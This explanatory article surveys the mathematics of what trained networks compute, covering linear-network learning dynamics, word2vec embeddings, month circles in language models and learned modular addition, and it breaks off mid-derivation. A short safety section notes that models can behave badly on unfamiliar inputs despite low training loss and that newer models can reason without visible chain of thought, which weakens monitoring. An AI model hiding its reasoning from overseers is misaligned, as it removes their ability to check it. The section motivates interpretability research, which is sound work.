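# How far mathematics explains what trained neural networks compute

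## What it means to explain a trained network mathematically

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Networks trained this way now translate text, recognise images, write software and prove theorems. Training produces a function that works, but no description of what the function does or how it does it.

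Theorists have been trying to supply that description since the mid-twentieth century. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) traces how their question has changed. They first asked what functions simple models could represent, and later when learning from a limited sample carries over to new data. Then large networks turned out to form structured internal representations that nobody had designed, and theorists had to explain those as well.

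### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is built from artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function σ, the activation function, to the total. According to *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (Kutyniok, 2022), the most common activation function is the ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, and a network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

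With one hidden layer of k neurons and a single output, the whole function fits on a line. Most authors call this a two-layer network, because it has two sets of weights:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ) + c

Here x is a list of d input numbers, and w₁·x means "multiply each input by its own weight and add the results". The a's, w's, b's and c are the network's k(d + 2) + 1 parameters, also called "weights" in the broad sense. The number of layers, the number of neurons and the choice of σ make up the architecture, which the designer fixes before training. σ must be non-linear, because otherwise any stack of layers reduces to a single linear formula.

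Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a single input x, as f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first neuron is active when x is positive, and the second when x is negative.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples, often the sum of the squared differences between its outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and steps the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. For example, a model with one weight, f(x) = wx, might be trained to output 2 for input 1 and 4 for input 2. Its loss is then (w − 2)² + (2w − 4)². Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent moves w to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and halves the remaining distance to 2 at every step.

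Engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, because the full data set is too large to process at every step. Theorists often study gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights move along a smooth curve. In both cases, the starting weights are drawn at random. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that no draw is preferred over any other, so the prediction of one randomly initialised network cannot be the fundamental object. An explanation therefore has to cover what many training runs share or describe how the outcome depends on the draw.

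### Complexity, not secrecy

An experimenter can record every weight, internal signal and gradient at every step of a neural network's training, and knows the exact equation that updates the weights. Few sciences have such complete access to what they study. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write, though people often call neural networks black boxes. Companies keep many of their models private, but this commercial barrier doesn't apply to anyone who has the file.

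In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released all 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download (Mo and Wu, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count*). Reading them at one per second would take nearly 90,000 years and would explain little, since a weight means something only in combination with the others. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the training equations, which are non-linear and couple the weights to one another, and of the training data, which no one has yet found a simple way to describe.

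### Four meanings of "understanding"

Someone who wants to understand a network may want to know which functions its architecture can represent with the best possible weights, and which of those functions training finds. They may also want to know the steps by which the trained network computes its function, or why training produced those steps rather than others that would compute the same function.

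These come apart even in tiny networks. Compare the absolute-value network above with a second one, also built from two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

The two networks give the same output for every x from −1 upwards. If the training examples all lie between −1 and 1, both have zero loss, and no test within that range can distinguish them. But they compute their outputs by different steps, and below −1 the outputs differ. At x = −3, the first gives 3 and the second gives 1. Knowing that the architecture can represent the absolute value is not enough to predict which of the two a training run will produce. The finished weights are enough to identify which one it produced, but they don't explain why.

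Kutyniok's survey divides the field in a similar way. It splits a network's total error into parts caused by the limits of the architecture, imperfect optimisation, and the gap between training data and new data. A fourth topic, explainability, concerns how a trained network reaches its decisions, and in 2022 Kutyniok called its mathematical foundations wide open. The explainability methods in the survey mostly score each input, such as each pixel of an image, by how much it mattered to a decision. These scores show where the network got its evidence, but not what it did with that evidence, which is harder to explain and is the subject of the later cases.

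### Why universal approximation does not answer the other questions

The best-known theorem about neural networks, the universal approximation theorem, concerns what they can represent. George Cybenko proved it for networks with one hidden layer. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any positive error tolerance, some such network approximates the function to within that tolerance everywhere on the set.

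Halverson's explanation of the mechanism starts with Cybenko's σ, the sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very large incoming weight turns the curve into a nearly vertical step, and the bias sets the step's position. Subtracting a second step, placed a little further along, leaves a bump that rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0. The output weights set the height of each bump. Enough narrow bumps side by side can approximate any continuous curve, much as the bars of a histogram do.

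According to Halverson, the theorem doesn't establish how many neurons a given accuracy requires or whether gradient descent will ever find weights that achieve it. An explanation needs still more that the theorem doesn't provide. The theorem holds for every continuous function, so it cannot identify the one that training found. Its bumps are a device for the proof, and a trained network need not use them; networks that learn to add on a clock face, for example, use waves. And since the theorem doesn't involve data, loss or gradient descent, it cannot explain why training led to one method rather than another.

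Experiments show that a network's capacity to represent functions explains little about what it learns. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) recalls Zhang and colleagues' finding that large networks reach zero training error even when random noise replaces the correct labels. A two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. If a network can memorise noise but instead learns something that works on new data, its flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

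### Why AI safety researchers want these accounts

The networks f and g are a simple example of a safety problem. Levine argues that the study of learned algorithms is a safety topic because several algorithms can fit the same training data, and the one that training selects determines how the system behaves on inputs unlike any it has met. Low loss doesn't protect against bad behavior on those inputs, because it doesn't show which algorithm was selected. Tests under familiar conditions don't show this either, since the candidate algorithms agree there.

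Levine notes that safety practice currently relies heavily on reading the chain of thought, the text that a language model writes while it works through a problem, but newer models can increasingly reason without writing any. Computer Weekly quotes the international AI safety report of 2026 as saying that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new abilities. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier AI company now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. Simon and colleagues add that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. A proof about two neurons is far from solving these problems, but the hope is that methods which work completely on small networks will show what a complete explanation of a large one would have to contain.

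### Symmetry, with a clock face

Most successful explanations rely on symmetry. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), by Bronstein, Bruna, Cohen and Veličković, informally defines a symmetry as a transformation that leaves some property of an object or system unchanged.

A clock face with twelve identical marks and no numerals looks the same after a turn by any whole number of hours. There are twelve different turns of this kind, counting the turn by zero. Doing two of them in a row has the same effect as a single turn from the twelve. For example, a turn by 5 hours and then a turn by 9 make 14, which is the same as a turn by 2. The turn by zero changes nothing, and every turn can be undone by one of the twelve, as a turn by 7 undoes a turn by 5. Mathematicians call a set with a combining rule like this a group. The formal definition also requires that the way a chain of combinations is bracketed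 makes no difference to the result.

The order of turns does not matter either, but in many groups order does matter. For example, if the clock can also be flipped left to right, turning it by 3 hours and then flipping it moves the mark at the top to 9 o'clock, while flipping it before turning it moves the mark to 3 o'clock.

A function is invariant under a group if transforming the input leaves the output alone. The number of hours from one mark to another is invariant under turns: from 2 to 7 is five hours, and if the whole face turns by 3, from 5 to 10 is still five hours. A function is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. "The mark directly opposite" is equivariant, since 2 goes to 8, and after a turn by 3 the mark at 5 goes to 11, which is 8 turned by 3. Writing g·x for the result of applying the transformation g to x, the two conditions are:

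invariant: f(g·x) = f(x)

equivariant: f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Whether a photograph contains a cat should not depend on where the cat is in the frame, so the answer should be invariant under shifts. An outline drawn around the cat should be equivariant, because it should move with the cat.

Weights have symmetries too. Swapping two hidden neurons in a two-layer network, along with all their weights, only changes the order of the terms in the sum. A network with ten different hidden neurons therefore has 3,628,800 arrangements that compute the same function. In the absolute-value network f, this symmetry of the weights helps explain the mirror symmetry of the task. Changing the sign of x swaps the outputs of the two neurons, which leaves their sum unchanged, so f(−x) = f(x) for every x. The rival g has no such swap, and it has the mirror symmetry only between −1 and 1.

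### Regularities in data

Collected data seldom have exact symmetries, but they do have regularities, and a network can exploit those just as well. Some words occur near each other more often than others. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measure this by comparing P(i,j), how often words i and j appear close together, with P(i)P(j), how often they would do so by chance:

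M(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))

The value is 0 for two words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 1 for two that appear together three times that often.

Karkada and colleagues found that how often the names of two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are. January and February, for example, appear together about as often as November and December. Shifting every month by one therefore leaves the statistics nearly unchanged, and the twelve possible shifts form the same group as the twelve turns of the clock. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, replaced the value for each pair of months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia with the average over all pairs equally far apart. The averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original values. A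 theory that assumes perfect symmetry is slightly wrong about the data, and whether the error matters has to be checked against the trained network.

### Three tests for an explanation

Every case in the sections that follow faces the same three questions.

An explanation of what a trained network computes has to specify the function, and if possible the steps, precisely enough that it could be shown to be wrong. Finding an internal signal that tracks some quantity is weak evidence that the network uses that quantity, because the signal may only be correlated with whatever produces the output. Levine's remedy is to replace the signal with the value it takes on a different input and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

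Part of explaining a trained network mathematically is identifying the symmetry or regularity it relies on, which allows predictions beyond the examples already tried. For example, someone who knows that a network f gives the same output for x and −x because of how its neurons pair up can predict its output at −3 from its output at 3, without running it again.

Someone can sometimes obtain a network's weights or outputs without training it. For the one-weight model above, multiplying each input by its target, adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared inputs gives (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2²) = 2, the value that gradient descent only approaches. Few networks have such a simple solution. For some tasks, such as the absolute value, a person can write down weights that work, which shows a full understanding of one method. Predicting the weights that training would have reached, up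 to reorderings of the neurons, or the outputs those weights would give, is harder because the theory must also account for the choice between f and g.

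## Linear networks and word embeddings, which learn the strongest patterns first

Predicting where training will end is easiest for a deep linear network, which has no activation function. Its layers only multiply and add, so together they reduce to a single linear formula that could be fit directly. Gradient descent on the network is still complicated, because the layers multiply one another and the best change to one depends on the current values of the rest. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the course of training exactly for a special family of starting weights. Simon and colleagues list deep linear networks among the solvable settings of deep learning, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics.

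### How training splits into modes

With one hidden layer and no biases, the network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) holding the weights of the two layers. Suppose there are two training examples, where the input (1, 0) should give (2.5, 1.5) and the input (0, 1) should give (1.5, 2.5). The matrix C with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) turns each input into the right output, so training is a search for two matrices whose product is C.

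In a larger data set, each entry of C is one output number times one input number, summed over all the examples, so C measures how inputs and outputs vary together. The derivation also requires whitened inputs, meaning input numbers that have been rescaled and mixed so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. The two inputs above already satisfy this. The loss is then the sum of the squared entries of C − W₂W₁, plus a constant that training cannot change.

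C multiplies the input (1, 1) by 4, giving (4, 4), and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every other input is a mixture of these two. For example, (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so C turns it into (2, 2) + (0.5, −0.5) = (2.5, 1.5). The task therefore has two modes. One has strength 4 and represents what the two input numbers have in common, and the other has strength 1 and represents the difference between them. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds the modes of any matrix. Each mode has an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength s.

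Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that send each mode through the hidden layer along its own direction, at right angles to the others, so that the modes never interfere. Let a be the weight that carries a mode from the input to the hidden layer, and b the weight that carries it on to the output. The network's current strength for that mode is u = ab, and the mode adds (s − ab)² to the loss. In suitable units of time, gradient flow gives:

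da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start equal they stay equal, because a² − b² is a conserved quantity. The product rule then gives an equation for u alone:

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows towards a limit. Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Starting from a small value u₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

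u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

Setting u = s/2 shows that a mode is half complete at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s. Apart from the logarithm, the time is inversely proportional to the strength. With u₀ = 0.001, the example works out as follows:

| Strength of mode | Time to reach half strength | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 5.75 |

When the strong mode reaches 99%, the weak one is still at about 2%. For a while, the network outputs roughly (2, 2) for both training inputs, as if the weak mode did not exist. The loss stays nearly flat until the weak mode starts to grow, then drops a second time.

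The ordering comes from having two layers. In a linear network with a single layer, the corresponding equation is du/dt = s − u, and every mode reaches half its strength at t = ln 2, or about 0.69, however strong it is. A second layer multiplies each mode's growth by the mode's own current size, so a modestly weaker mode is learned much later. According to *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), theorists use deep linear networks because extra layers dramatically change the course of learning, even though the network can still compute only linear functions.

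### Other starting weights, other training methods

The special starting weights can only be set by someone who already knows the modes, so they are not useful in practice. Saxe and colleagues therefore ran simulations from small random weights, using 32 input patterns that each had 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The modes competed, which delayed learning somewhat, but the formula still approximated the curves well. It also worked reasonably well for a network with a non-linear activation function on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues expected that to depend on the problem.

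Later work explains why the special start matters so little. When the starting weights are tiny, their directions line up with the modes long before their sizes change noticeably, and from then on the formula applies. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a precise version of this in the limit of very small starting weights. As the starting size shrinks, the time the network stays near each plateau grows with the logarithm of one over that size, while the time it takes to move to the next plateau does not grow. On each plateau, the network computes exactly the modes above a certain strength.

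Plain gradient descent on an ordinary squared loss learns the strongest patterns first, but changing the training method or the loss can remove this order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) restates the one-at-a-time result for gradient flow and gives a separate theorem for spectral gradient descent, an idealised relative of the Muon training method that rescales every mode of the gradient to the same size before each step. In the two-mode example, a and b then grow at the same constant rate in both modes, so u grows as t². The weak mode therefore finishes first, reaching its full strength of 1 at t = 1, while the strong mode reaches 4 at t = 2. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a simplified model of next-word prediction learns all its modes simultaneously when the squared loss has suitable weights.

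### The final function without training

We can tell without running gradient descent that the trained network in the example computes C. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than the task has modes, the network keeps only the strongest modes, one for each neuron. Saxe and colleagues explain that every other resting point is unstable, so a small disturbance sets the weights moving again. With a single hidden neuron, the network in the example ends at the matrix with 2 in every entry.

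The formula also gives the function at every moment before training ends, which is useful because engineers often stop training early. The weakest modes of real data are mostly noise. A network that trains for too long starts to learn this noise, as the Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* explained to a general audience in 2020.

Different weights can compute the same function. For example, ab = 4 both when a = b = 2 and when a = 4 and b = 1. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes the full set of weights with which a two-layer linear network reaches the lowest possible loss. The set is so large that the hidden layer can represent the training items in almost any arrangement. The paper includes an example in which the weights arrange the items in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs.

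The freedom nearly disappears among the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights. In these solutions, the data determine how similar any two items are in the hidden layer, so the hidden representations can differ only by rotations and reflections. For a single mode of strength 4, the smallest sum is 8, at a = b = 2, which is also where training from small equal weights ends. Braun and colleagues found another reason to expect such solutions. A network must use a task-specific representation to tolerate random disturbances of its weights, but not to tolerate noise in its inputs. So a researcher who finds a meaningful pattern inside a linear network learns something about how training went as well as about the function.

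### Word embeddings as a factorised table

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary its own list of numbers, often a few hundred long. In word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, a computer goes through a large body of text and adjusts the lists. It raises the inner product of two words' lists when the words occur near each other, and lowers it when the words are drawn at random. The inner product is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The procedure uses no information about what words mean, yet the finished lists can complete analogies by arithmetic. For example, taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

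Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that if word2vec's lists of numbers could be as long as the vocabulary, the inner product of two words' lists would equal the logarithm of how many times more often than chance the words occur together. Real lists are far too short to match this value for every pair of words, and nobody knew which inner products training produced instead. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked this out for a close approximation of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*.

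Write p for how often two words occur together, q for how often they would do so by chance, and z for the inner product of their lists. The pair's contribution to the word2vec loss is

p·log(1 + e^(−z)) + q·log(1 + e^z)

When z is small, the two logarithms are close to log 2 − z/2 + z²/8 and log 2 + z/2 + z²/8. Substituting these and completing the square gives

(p + q)/8 · (z − M)² + constant, with M = (p − q) / ½(p + q)

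Training therefore pulls each inner product towards M, the measure of co-occurrence from the earlier example of the months, with a force proportional to p + q. The second approximation weights the pairs so that this force is the same for all of them. The usual word2vec settings already come close to this because they discount very frequent words.

The remaining problem is to factorise a matrix. The values of M for all pairs of words form a large square table, and training fits a short list of numbers to each word so that the lists' inner products reproduce the table as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. The table's modes are its eigenvectors, the patterns that multiplication by the table only rescales, each by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. The best lists of length d use the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by √λ. The mathematics matches that of the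 two-layer linear network with a = b, so embeddings that start small acquire the eigenvectors one after another, each along an S-shaped curve and in a time roughly proportional to 1/λ.

### How closely the prediction matches word2vec

Karkada and colleagues trained both the original word2vec and their approximate version on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a list of 200 numbers for each word. They also factorised M directly, without training, which took about ten minutes on one inexpensive graphics card. For comparison, they factorised two older tables, the logarithm from Levy and Goldberg's result and the same table with its negative entries set to zero. The table below gives the share of analogies each method completed and, for two sets of word pairs, how well its similarity scores agreed with the benchmarks.

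| Method | Analogies completed | MEN similarity test | WordSim353 similarity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Approximate version, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M, factorised directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Logarithm, negatives set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Logarithm | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

A calculation from word counts scores within two percentage points of the trained model on analogies. The logarithm fails because it becomes hugely negative for pairs of words that almost never appear together, and a least-squares fit then uses most of its capacity to fit those pairs. The entries of M, by contrast, always lie between −2 and 2. The similarity tests separate the methods less clearly, since the third direct factorisation, which sets negative values to zero, also scores well on them.

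The two trained models also have similar internal features. In both, the first direction corresponds to personal names (common in Wikipedia's biographies), the second to government and the third to geography. The eleventh direction in word2vec, with words such as "combat", "naval" and "artillery", appears as the tenth in the approximate version. By the hundredth direction, the features in both models are hard to name. The predicted learning curves matched the measured ones even though the experiment broke several of the theory's assumptions by using small batches of text and ordinary starting weights. Karkada and colleagues extend the theory from special to random starting weights with a derivation that drops terms which become small, and they leave the rigorous proof to future work.

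Their account also helps explain when analogies work. The difference between the embeddings of "went" and "going" should be about the same as the difference between the same two forms of any other verb. Karkada and colleagues found that such differences combine a shared signal, concentrated in a few of the stronger modes, with something that looks like random noise. As the embeddings acquire more modes, the signal at first grows faster than the noise, and later the noise catches up.

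### Why the months lie on a circle

Factorising M for a whole vocabulary takes a computer, but for some groups of words a symmetry makes it possible by hand. For example, the value of M for two months depends almost only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Karkada and colleagues (2026) used this near-symmetry to predict the shape that the months form in the embeddings.

The four seasons are enough to show how. Suppose M has these (invented) values:

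| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front. Multiplying it by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.2, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2.

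The first of these four patterns is a cosine wave sampled at quarter turns, and the second is the matching sine wave. Rescaling each of these two patterns to length 1 and multiplying by √0.8 puts spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), which are four points on a circle in calendar order. The constant pattern moves all the seasons by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the shape. The alternating pattern lifts spring and autumn slightly and lowers summer and winter. The circle is the dominant shape as long as neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones.

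With n words in a cycle, let c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on be the values of M at distances 0, 1, 2 and so on around it. Any wave that completes a whole number k of cycles is an eigenvector, because shifting a wave produces a combination of the sine and the cosine of the same frequency, and the sine parts cancel when the distances forwards and backwards have equal values. The eigenvalue is

λₖ = c₀ + c₁cos(2πk/n) + c₂cos(4πk/n) + … + cₙ₋₁cos(2π(n−1)k/n)

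The sine and cosine of each frequency share this eigenvalue, so each frequency contributes a circle. For the months of the year, the values of M fall off roughly exponentially with the distance between two months, so the once-a-year wave is the strongest and the twice-a-year wave is second. Adding one coordinate from the twice-a-year wave bends the circle into a saddle shape. Earlier researchers had seen this shape in language models but had not explained it.

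Real counts break the symmetry slightly. In the Wikipedia counts from *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, the two eigenvalues of the first circle are 2.17 and 1.59 rather than equal, so the circle is an oval about 17% longer in one direction than the other. The next pair is 0.88 and 0.76. Much of the error came from the word "May", which appears about six times as often as any other month because it is usually a verb. Keeping only the uses that looked like dates raised the cosine similarity between predicted and actual month vectors from 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement.

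### Years, places and a deleted statistic

The theory predicts an open curve for years, because they don't repeat in a cycle, with waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves in embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the two world wars, which get far more coverage on Wikipedia than the years around them. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance on the map roughly reproduced the large-scale patterns. The slow waves also explain an earlier finding that researchers can read a year or a latitude out of a language model with a simple weighted sum, because a few of these waves are enough to reconstruct a position approximately. Each faster wave makes the reconstruction more precise.

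The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute scale. Its simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the M for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The argument works under a weaker assumption, but then requires a calculation over the whole vocabulary.

In a more surprising experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed the statistic that the derivation relies on. They set M to zero for all pairs of months, as if months occurred together only by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order, in embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word and a vocabulary of 25,000. The information comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the time of year affects how a large part of the vocabulary is used. Ten strongly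 seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The symmetry therefore belongs to a hidden variable, the season, which affects the counts for many words at once, including those for pairs of months.

Karkada and colleagues noted that nobody had yet explained the geometry of hierarchical concepts, such as the relation between "animal" and "dog". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) has since traced that geometry to co-occurrence as well, using counts of how often nouns appear within 16 words of each other on Wikipedia.

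### Circles inside language models

Large language models predict the next word from everything that came before it, so a theory of word pairs may not apply to them. Karkada and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, by giving it sentences such as "The month of the year is January" and recording its internal signals at the last word. The signals for the months form the circle that the theory predicts. If the model gets only the word "May", that month stays off the circle through all the layers. With the full sentence, it moves closer to the circle from layer to layer. A fixed list of numbers for each word cannot adapt to the sentence like this, and the theory does not describe how the model does it.

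Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had found such circles before there was a theory for them. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal signals into a few recurring components, and looked for groups of components that belong together. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in Mistral 7B. They then tested whether the models use these circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

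| Model | Day questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as guessing, so a circle alone is no evidence that a model can calculate with it. In the two stronger models, Engels and colleagues moved one day's point on the circle to the position of another day and replaced the rest of the signal at that word with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire signal did. The circle therefore contains most of the information these models use to identify the day.

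They also reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same shifts, but they were tiny. The hour moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. When they pushed the signal halfway towards the next day, the model's predicted hour for a train's departure changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

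Gupta and colleagues also moved the signal steadily around the ring at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as though there were seven separate states. They caution that researchers don't yet fully understand why changing a network's signals has so little effect in some regions, and that days may be a special case because there are only seven.

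This conflicts with the theory less than it seems to. The derivation gives one point for each word but doesn't cover the gaps between points, which a researcher fills in by drawing a curve. Embeddings can fill those gaps where words exist for the positions in between. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates followed the predicted curves all the way around the year.

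### What linear theories leave out

A linear network without biases always gives −f(x) for the input −x, so it cannot compute even the absolute value from the earlier example. The theory of word2vec is limited because it uses only counts of word pairs, which are almost the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". It also assumes a particular weighting of the pairs. For arbitrary weightings, Karkada and colleagues can't say which factorisation training finds, and computing the best one is hard in general.

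For language models, the theory predicts how some representations are arranged, but not how the model computes with them. For example, if a model represents hours as points on a circle, adding the coordinates for 3 o'clock and 5 o'clock gives a point in the direction of 4 o'clock, but the correct sum is 8. To find the position of the sum, the model has to multiply coordinates together, which a linear layer cannot do.

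## The algorithm networks learn for modular addition

Networks with a non-linear activation function can learn modular addition, such as adding hours on a clock face, from examples. Researchers have studied their method more closely than that of almost any other trained network.

Modular addition means adding two numbers, x and y, and taking the remainder after dividing by a whole number p, called the modulus. This remainder is written (x + y) mod p. With p = 12, for example, 8 + 6 gives 2. The inputs x and y run from 0 to p − 1, so there are only p² possible pairs, and researchers can test a network on all of them. The network receives each input as a list of p numbers, with a 1 in the position for that input and 0 everywhere else. This format doesn't encode the order of the inputs, such as the fact that 5 comes after 4. The network outputs p scores, one for each candidate answer, and its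 answer is the candidate with the highest score.

The task has the symmetry of a clock with p hours. Raising x by 1 always moves the right answer forward by 1, so the function is equivariant under rotations of the clock. Waves suit such a task because shifting a wave changes only its phase. Swapping x and y doesn't change the answer, and this symmetry affects the phases that networks learn.

### Reverse-engineering a small transformer

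In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. A transformer first looks up an embedding for each input symbol. A step called attention then combines information from different positions in the input, and a hidden layer of neurons processes the result. This transformer had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and, after a long delay that the next section explains, answered nearly all the others correctly.

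Nanda and colleagues worked out the following method from the weights. The embedding turns x into cos(θx) and sin(θx), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where θ = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This k is the frequency, the number of times the wave repeats as x goes from 0 to 113. Attention and the hidden layer then multiply the coordinates of x and y to find the point for their sum:

cos(θ(x + y)) = cos(θx)cos(θy) − sin(θx)sin(θy)

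sin(θ(x + y)) = sin(θx)cos(θy) + cos(θx)sin(θy)

The output layer compares this point with the point for each candidate answer z:

cos(θ(x + y − z)) = cos(θ(x + y))cos(θz) + sin(θ(x + y))sin(θz)

The result reaches its maximum of 1 when z is the right answer. But the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so with a single frequency a tiny error could lead the network to choose a wrong answer. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. All five waves peak at the right answer, and elsewhere they mostly cancel.

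Some of the evidence comes from the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them. The matrix that converts the hidden neurons into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(θ(x + y)) and sin(θ(x + y)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' signals.

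These patterns could still be by-products of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply raised the loss, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network gets by giving every answer the same score. Replacing the signals of 433 neurons with formulas built from waves of a single frequency raised the loss by only 3%. The parts of the network that the explanation leaves out contribute little, and on balance they make its performance slightly worse.

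*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still describes this analysis as having recovered the learned algorithm. Later researchers have questioned which part of the network does the multiplying, but they agree that the network uses waves.

### Weights that a person can write down

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a formula for weights that solve the task without any training. The network has one hidden layer, no attention and no biases, and its activation function squares its input. Each hidden neuron has a frequency k, with θ = 2πk/p, and two random phases α and β. Its weights are all cosine waves:

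from input x: cos(θx + α)

from input y: cos(θy + β)

to output z: cos(θz + α + β)

The output phase is the sum of the two input phases. To see why this works, start with the neuron's activation, which is the square of the sum of its two input weights:

cos²(θx + α) + cos²(θy + β) + 2cos(θx + α)cos(θy + β)

The two squares each depend on only one of the inputs, so neither contains any information about the sum. The product does, because 2cos(A)cos(B) = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) turns it into

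cos(θ(x + y) + α + β) + cos(θ(x − y) + α − β)

The output weight then multiplies everything by cos(θz + α + β). Applying the same identity to the wave that contains x + y gives

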